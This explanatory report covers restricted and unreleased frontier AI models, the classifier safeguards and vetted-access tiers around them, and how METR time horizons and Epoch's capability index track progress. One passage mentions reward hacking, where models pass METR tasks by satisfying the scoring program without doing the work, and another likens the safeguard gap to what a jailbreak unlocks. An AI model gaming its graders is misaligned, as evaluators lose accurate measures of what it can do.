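# How fast frontier AI is advancing, and what restricted and unreleased models can do

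## What separates a public AI model from a restricted or an unreleased one?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The best-known ones are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, all developed by American companies. By late 2026 the most capable systems existed in several forms. Anyone with an account can use the public version. Users the developer has vetted can get a restricted version that helps with work the public one blocks, mostly in computer security and biology. The developer often also has a newer, unreleased model that almost nobody outside the company has tried.

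The claim that a company "has something stronger than what it sells" can mean three things. The company may be selling the stronger model with some of its abilities blocked, it may have given selected partners a different and stronger model, or it may have trained a model that it has not released. Anthropic's Claude Mythos line, for example, went through all three situations within a few months of 2026.

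### What surrounds the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts to improve its performance. Customers never receive the weights of Claude or GPT. They send requests to a server, where other software inspects each request before the model answers it and may inspect the answer before sending it back. A company can therefore sell two products that use the same weights but apply different rules. It can't enforce those rules on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because whoever runs the model can remove its protections.

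Those protections are called safeguards, and they keep a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Some are in the model's weights, since developers train models to refuse certain requests. The most important safeguard outside the weights is the classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and can block them. When a classifier blocks something, the product can refuse outright or hand the request to a less capable model, a step called fallback.

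Claude Fable 5, the public model that Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, redirects some requests to a weaker model. As Anthropic described it at launch, classifiers look for three kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a competing model). If a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next-most-capable model at the time, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This protects against misuse only if Opus 4.8 is unable to complete the high-risk requests, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* gave that inability as the reasoning for the swap.

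Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback, and that in the rest Fable 5 performs effectively as well as the version with fewer safeguards. Fallbacks would have been rare for many programmers but constant for a biologist, because at launch Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The company made this restriction broad on purpose. In a later post on the biology safeguards, it explained that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the public model by weeks or months. According to the same post, such a classifier is based on written rules about what to allow and block, and Anthropic's staff narrowed it by rewriting those rules to allow harmless uses.

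### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it available to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to break into a system. Over the preceding weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The same skill would be just as useful to attackers, and Anthropic said it needed better safeguards before it could offer models of this class to everyone.

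In the meantime, the company set up a program for defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Members use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The program was meant to give them a head start before other developers, or attackers, had models as good. On June 2 Anthropic added 150 organizations, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

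An unreleased model is one that only its developer, and perhaps a few testers or partners, can use. In April, for example, Anthropic called Mythos Preview "unreleased" while naming companies that already had access to it, some of them for several weeks.

During this period the partners had a different model from the public. The next-best Claude in April, Opus 4.6, had its own weights, so removing all its restrictions would not have turned it into Mythos Preview.

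That changed on June 9, when Anthropic released one new model under two names. Fable 5 was for everyone, and Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, was for Glasswing members. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. From then on, the public and Glasswing members used models with the same weights. (Both versions went offline for a time that month under a US government directive.) The two later releases kept this arrangement, and each made more people eligible to apply for Mythos.

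| Date in 2026 | Public version | Restricted version | Who could get the restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | None; the next-best Claude was Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing members: about 50 organizations, then 150 more from June 2 |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Glasswing members, with selected biology researchers to follow |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, at first only in US organizations |
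| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Applicants who pass a cybersecurity or life-sciences verification program |

The line between the two versions has also moved. In September, Anthropic began letting the public version search for software vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) and scans of compiled programs still went to Opus models. A rewritten biology classifier flagged harmless elementary biology and medical questions 85% less often. Anthropic also applied it to the older Fable 5, so people still using that June model got more out of it without any new training. Since a public version can gain abilities from a change of rules alone, higher test scores in a later month don't necessarily reflect new training.

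### Who counts as a vetted user

Anthropic was exempting some customers from its classifiers before Mythos existed. In an earlier safety document, it described vetting these customers by hand, checking each organization's legitimacy, record of following the rules, and information security. In 2026, the scale of these exemptions changed, and so did who could request them.

The main route is now the Cyber Verification Program. It first offered reduced safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6 Anthropic extended it to Mythos and split it into three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Individuals can apply for it, including independent researchers and people who hunt bugs for rewards. Red Team Access is for organizations whose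 staff attack systems with permission. It allows exploit development, requires background checks, and has a default cap of 75 approved users per organization. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

In April, Anthropic picked a few dozen organizations for access. Now an individual researcher with a paid plan and a passport can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Both arrangements are called "restricted," so readers can't tell much from the word alone about how many people have a model.

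Anthropic developed a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biology with the US government. It gives professional researchers a Mythos model with safeguards designed for research and development. All the other safeguards stay on, so a vaccine researcher in the program does not get the model's hacking abilities.

Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on Mythos 5.2 to the user's program and tier. It warns that approved users may still be blocked, and it bans some uses in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as lacking the cybersecurity and biology safeguards of Fable, the public version, which is adequate as a summary for shoppers but too simple. "Mythos 5.2" refers to one set of weights under several sets of rules, and few customers may ever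 use the fully unblocked model that appears in some test results.

Companies can also benefit from the restricted model without having access to it. Since August 21, Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities, has run on Mythos. Customers get a list of findings and suggested fixes but cannot type instructions to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets someone steer the model toward an attack, while a patch alone is much less useful to an attacker.

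### OpenAI and Google

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that selective access had become a common strategy for the models best at hacking by June 2026. In April, while Anthropic was still choosing its partners one by one, OpenAI planned to open its cyber tools to thousands of individuals who passed identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic's October tiers look much like that plan.

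OpenAI's program is called Trusted Access for Cyber, and approved defenders get fewer refusals from the classifiers, as OpenAI explained for GPT-5.5. A related program, Daybreak, gives defenders access to cyber models and other tools, and has had two access tiers since August. The current public line, GPT-6 Astra, came out on September 3. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra helped with defensive tasks such as security code review at launch and blocked exploit creation, with more complex work to follow for Daybreak users.

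OpenAI also makes separate cyber models, for which the comparison with Fable and Mythos is weaker. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, called the newest one, from November 5, an Astra model. But OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the limits that researchers set. This seems to mean extra training on top of Astra. If so, the two products have different weights, and a gap between their scores reflects training as well as safeguards.

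Google also appears to offer the most cyber-capable configurations of Gemini 3.8 Flash only through a separate access tier, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a market analysis from around the time of Astra's launch.

### Models that have not come out

Astra also existed before customers could buy it. In early August OpenAI said it was delaying the release because Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. "Critical" is a threshold in OpenAI's own risk rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra reached it because, given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance.

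During those weeks, anyone judging OpenAI by its public products was looking at an older model, GPT-5.6. The vetted defenders also had GPT-5.6, in a more permissive version that OpenAI gave them on August 10. Two days before the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that the US government was among the testers with full access to Astra's cyber abilities. GPT-5.6 had also started with a limited preview, which OpenAI arranged at the government's request for partners whose names it shared with officials.

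Some models stop at this stage. In late September, OpenAI pulled the planned release of GPT-6.1 over safety worries, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. A developer can also use a model internally without selling it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the version that followed in November, has a section on the company's internal use of the model. The release lag is the time between a developer having a capability and the public getting access to it. Outsiders usually learn how long it was only afterwards, if at all.

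Comparing the same weights with safeguards on and off, as with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, shows what a misuser could gain. This safeguard gap is roughly what someone would unlock with a successful jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. How partners' access compares with the public's depends on the date. In April 2026 Anthropic's partners had a better model than the public did, and since June 9 they have had the same model with more of it unlocked. Neither comparison shows how advanced the technology is, because a developer's strongest model may not be in any product yet, as was the case with OpenAI's Astra in August 2026.

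## How is AI capability measured over time?

Measuring AI progress since 2020 requires a scale on which models from 2020 and 2026 both get meaningful scores. Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are good for ranking models of similar strength, but a single benchmark rarely stays useful long enough to show a trend over several years.

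A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. A test that is too hard has the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both score near the top on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding. Neither test can therefore measure the progress from GPT-2 to o3.

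Scores on a single benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve over the years, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. They may level off at the end only because the test has no harder questions left. A harder test starts a new curve at low scores, and 30% on the new test can't be compared with 90% on the old one.

Two methods now avoid this problem. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, rates tasks by how long people take to complete them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

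### Time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, METR, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a financial testing tool run 30 times faster.

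METR paid skilled professionals with an average of about five years of experience to do the tasks, and timed them. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. AI models then try the same tasks, typically eight times each, and a program marks every attempt as pass or fail.

The next step is to fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time:

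p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The fit uses the values of h and β that make the model's actual passes and fails most probable. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), which is easier to calculate by hand.

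Suppose a model tries ten tasks of each of five lengths, eight times each. These numbers are invented:

| Human time for the task | Passes out of 80 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 75 | 93.75% |
| 15 minutes | 64 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 40 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 16 | 20% |
| 15 hours | 5 | 6.25% |

A curve with h = 1 hour and β = 1 fits these results exactly, so the 50% horizon is one hour. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 15 minutes in this example. Real results never fit a curve this exactly. For the models in the original paper, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

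METR also gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. It sorts tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

To get a trend, METR plots the horizons of frontier models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line on this logarithmic scale means the horizon is growing exponentially, and the slope gives the doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double. If the best models in January of three successive years had horizons of 15 minutes, one hour and four hours (again invented), the horizon would be doubling every six months.

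### From doubling time to yearly growth

Some sources report a doubling time and others a growth factor per year. The conversion is:

growth per year = 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

METR's original paper gives a doubling time of seven months, which means growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year. A doubling time of 129 days means a factor of about 7, and one of 89 days means about 17. Modest changes in the doubling time have large effects on annual growth because the doubling time is in the exponent.

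### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. According to the same page, GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such a model may therefore be almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail at a particular two-hour job, and the horizon can't be used to predict which.

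METR compares AI with human testers who had the same instructions and no prior experience with the project. Kwa and colleagues found that, on some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. A model that completes a job that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore save an experienced employee about an hour.

A long task in METR's sense is one whose later steps depend on earlier ones, such as debugging a system in which each fix exposes a new fault. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work.

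METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that can check the result, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, although Kwa and colleagues found that performance on both was improving at a similar rate. An eight-hour horizon is therefore weak evidence that a model can replace someone who works eight-hour days.

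### How far to trust the numbers

The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

In a March 2026 note, METR (2026) compared estimated task lengths with measured times for tasks that had both, and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at 12 hours could plausibly take three. These errors don't cancel out among the longest tasks, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up in that group. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

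Another error works in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that defeated most of the people who tried it can look short. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the failed attempts included and got horizons 28–47% longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that changes all the human times by the same factor also changes every model's horizon by the same factor. The doubling time would be wrong if the errors differed between short and long tasks, for example because METR gave the hard tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test that.

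The choice of tasks also has a large effect. When METR moved to the larger set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. This made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which means annual growth rose from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. Random variation between runs and a change of testing software account for some of the difference, but METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty.

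METR has so few long tasks that a handful of them can decide a result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which frontier models' horizons moved during 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on the full 2026 set. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the figure dropped to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because those included a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

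The choice of curve also affects the estimates. A logistic curve implies almost no failures on very short tasks, but Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. These differences are large, but most fall within METR's published error bars, which often reach a factor of two in each direction.

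Time horizons can be hard to interpret even when they are accurate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), by UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian, compares the estimated difficulty of each task for AI with the time it takes a human. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. If models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range quickly, the trend there may have looked faster than it was.

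METR's data also don't show which curve the growth follows. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the data, including one that keeps accelerating and one that levels off. All four fit equally well and differ only in their forecasts. The same analysis estimates that METR's 80% horizons are too high by roughly a factor of ten, because METR's formula ignores how much tasks of equal length vary in difficulty.

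Models sometimes pass a task by satisfying the scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspect runs, which several people then review and re-score where necessary. METR describes this procedure on its results page but doesn't give the overall share of successes that reviewers overturned. A few wrong calls would hardly matter on short tasks, but they could noticeably change a top model's time horizon because there are only 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

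The time horizon was meant to avoid saturation, but by 2026 it was running into the same problem. In February, METR (2026) called even the enlarged task set nearly saturated. In May it added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had given to selected partners, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to show where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends mostly on assumptions.

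METR responded with a harder set of tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the first results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and tasks that call for judgment. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Tasks like this are closer to what researchers do, but a person has to grade them, and it's harder to estimate how long they should take.

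### Capability index

Epoch's method needs no human timing at all. A capability index is a single score per model, fitted to its results on many benchmarks. The underlying statistics, called item response theory, come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Ho and colleagues use this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as ability rises. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The curve has the same S shape as METR's, but METR sets a task's difficulty in advance from how long it takes humans, while this method estimates the unknown difficulties from the scores, along with the abilities.

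To fit the curves, a computer starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

This is how two benchmarks can end up on one scale even if no model ever took both. Take two models and three tests, with invented scores and all slopes set to 1:

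| | Old test | Middle test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P (2021) | 88% | 27% | Not run |
| Model Q (2024) | Not run | 88% | 27% |

Let the old test have difficulty 0. On this curve, P's score of 88% on the old test puts it 2 units above that test, so P has ability 2. Its score of 27% on the middle test puts it 1 unit below, so the middle test has difficulty 3. Q is 2 units above the middle test, at 5, and the new test is 1 unit above Q, at 6. The new test is therefore 6 units harder than the old one. Running P on the new test would have been nearly pointless, since the formula predicts a score of about 2%. It also predicts that Q would have scored over 99% on the old test.

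The example also shows that the method is fragile when scores fall near the flat ends of the curve. If Q had scored 95% on the middle test instead of 88%, its estimated ability would be 5.9, almost a full unit higher, and the new test's estimated difficulty would rise with it. In the middle of the curve, the same seven-point increase, from 50% to 57%, would raise the ability estimate by less than 0.3 of a unit. Reliable links between old and new tests depend on scores away from the flat ends, which is why the index needs many overlapping models and benchmarks. It's also why Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well.

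The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. Neither would stretching the whole scale and shrinking the slopes to match. The scale therefore needs a chosen zero and unit size, which the paper sets by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch updates as results come in, uses the same method with rescaled numbers.

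Anthropic computes its own version of this index, which includes results from its internal tests. Its scores are not comparable with Epoch's, because using a different set of benchmarks changes the benchmarks' estimated difficulty and therefore the estimated ability of the same model. Anthropic's index can still show whether the company's models are improving faster than before.

Even within one version, the raw score means little to most people. On the paper's scale GPT-4 had 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. One way to read other scores is to count in jumps of that size: o1-mini, at 2.16, was about halfway between the two. Another way is to convert the score into a time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the index predicts METR's results fairly well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), with the formula

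time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's later estimate of 214 minutes. It also means that a steady rise on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, which doubles with every 0.19-unit increase. *BRIDGE* (2026) combines the two methods more closely. It estimates task difficulty from model performance and calibrates the result to human completion times, so researchers can predict how long a new benchmark's tasks would take people without timing anyone.

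The index assumes that one number can describe a model's ability across coding, mathematics, images and other areas, a weakness that the time horizon mostly avoids by sticking to software. When Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark. On a benchmark that involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Google's Gemini models scored higher. A company that concentrates on coding can therefore rise or fall on the index depending on how many coding benchmarks it includes.

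Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the problem affects every available measure. Calling one model a bigger leap than another requires a scale whose units always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature, and no measure of AI capability has such units. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data supports this for the time horizon. For the index, "one unit" is whatever makes the S-curves fit. Both measures can still rank models and show that they have improved a great deal, but the lack of consistent units weakens claims that depend on the exact shape of the curve.

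People now use index scores to estimate time horizons for models that METR's tasks can no longer measure, but this conversion can hide how far the estimates are from anything measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such estimates with what OpenAI and Google reported about AI use on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of that gap is expected, since work inside a company is much messier than a benchmark task. But a horizon estimated from an index score applies to clean, self-contained software tasks, and anyone who uses it for ordinary research work could be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

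## How fast is capability advancing?

In late 2026, the length of the software tasks that the best AI models could complete was doubling roughly every four months. On a set of real freelance projects, the best model matched or beat the professional's work 41% of the time, up from 2.5% a year earlier. Tests of hacking skill show growth about as fast as the software tests. These results agree much more closely on how fast models are improving than on how useful they already are.

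### Time horizons

In METR's longest series, which starts with GPT-2, the 50% time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. A fit to models released since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days. METR's confidence interval for that figure is 107 to 161 days, which means the time horizon grows by a factor of 4.8 to 10.6 a year. Starting the fit in 2024 gives a doubling time of 89 days, with no published interval.

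| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
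| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026, to partners only | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | – |

The figure for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours until METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The figures in the rows above it date from before the correction and may also have changed slightly.

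The last row comes from the harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same reporting gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

We can check that result against the older trends. Astra came out 210 days after Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours. A doubling time of 196 days predicts a horizon of 25 hours for Astra, 131 days predicts 36 hours, and 89 days predicts 62 hours. The 131-day trend, which covers the period since 2023, comes closest to a working week of about 40 hours. The check is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements and the Opus 4.6 figure has a wide interval.

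The 89-day figure is the most doubtful of the three, because the horizons of 2024 models started in the 2-to-30-minute range, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of five or six minutes, and nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour.

But growth stayed fast after models left that range. The horizon rose from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in a little under a year, doubling about every 97 days. The easy stretch therefore can't explain all of the recent speed. Nguyen and Fithian, who identified that stretch, do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

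The horizons are less certain than the doubling times. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between human testers would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A factor of 2.3 is equivalent to about five months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

METR has also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of that estimate relies mainly on a capability index and includes internal models, so it isn't another interpretation of the time-horizon chart. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the estimate at length.

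### Why the newest models often have no figure

In May 2026, METR's results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. This is partly because an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. METR runs each task six times, fixes whatever breaks, and has several people check suspicious successes. It also prioritizes evaluations that inform judgments about the risks of autonomous AI. METR publishes a time horizon only once the model is public and it is confident in the estimate, and it warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

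Existing test tasks limit how well evaluators can measure the strongest models. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it described the model as the most capable it had trained. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's time horizon.

For example, on METR's curve with a slope of 1, a hypothetical model with a horizon of 400 hours would pass 16-hour tasks about 96% of the time, and one with a horizon of 4,000 hours would pass them 99.6% of the time. Over 38 tasks of that length, the first model should fail once or twice and the second probably not at all. One broken task or grading mistake would be enough to make the two indistinguishable, although their horizons differ by a factor of ten. The results could still rule out a horizon of four hours, which is why METR can sometimes give a lower bound when it can't give an estimate.

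METR's findings are also sometimes published without a number. When summarizing its safety tests of Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic said METR's results were consistent with its own assessment that the model remained well below its human researchers and engineers. That helps readers judge one kind of risk, but they can't plot it on a chart.

The old series ended with the early Mythos Preview in May 2026. For the next six months, the chart showed no progress beyond 16 hours, while Anthropic released Fable 5 and OpenAI released Astra. The points are missing because of the test's limits, so the gap is not evidence of whether progress had slowed.

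### A forecast withdrawn after seven weeks

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting and joined METR in early 2026, published predictions on January 14 of that year. Opus 4.5, the best measured model at the time, had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might have been faster than that trend. Cotra gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

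On March 5, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had already reached a horizon of about 12 hours. One more doubling would bring the horizon to 24 hours, and ten months of the year remained.

Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, given its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The raw results were more persuasive. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time, and solved four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very detailed specifications, jobs that would take one person weeks or months. The browser and compiler were imperfect but better than one would expect from a 12-hour horizon.

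The full post, republished as *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, gives a new guess of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, if a time horizon that long could still be measured. So far this looks like an overcorrection. METR's November result of about a working week is well above the original median of 24 hours, but close to the 40 hours that Cotra had given as the top of the likely range. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September and the 3.6-month doubling continued, a model released on the last day of December would reach about 85 hours. Measurement error could easily account for the difference between 85 and 100 hours, so the new guess may still be right.

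The same post raises a problem with extending the measure much further. People can split a month-long software project among several workers, and they nearly always split one that would take a single person years, but they can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the one before. If most large projects are collections of shorter tasks, a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to work through much larger ones, with some copies managing and others doing the pieces. Its measured horizon could then rise sharply without a matching increase in skill.

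Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring projects by the calendar time a large team would need, which should grow more slowly than one person's working time as projects get bigger. For the tasks METR had used until then, the two measures were nearly the same.

### Security tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures time horizons for hacking. In its tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the others. It reports the horizon at 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%.

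AISI's estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which raised the implied annual growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. AISI's latest published update, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May), reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

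The 4.7-month figure does not depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The small number of long tasks is a bigger weakness. Only six take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

AISI got those results while limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so that old and new models work under the same limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon, and GPT-5.5 also solves the sixth long task every time. The published horizons therefore understate what a well-funded attacker or defender could get from the newest models. They understate older models by less, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

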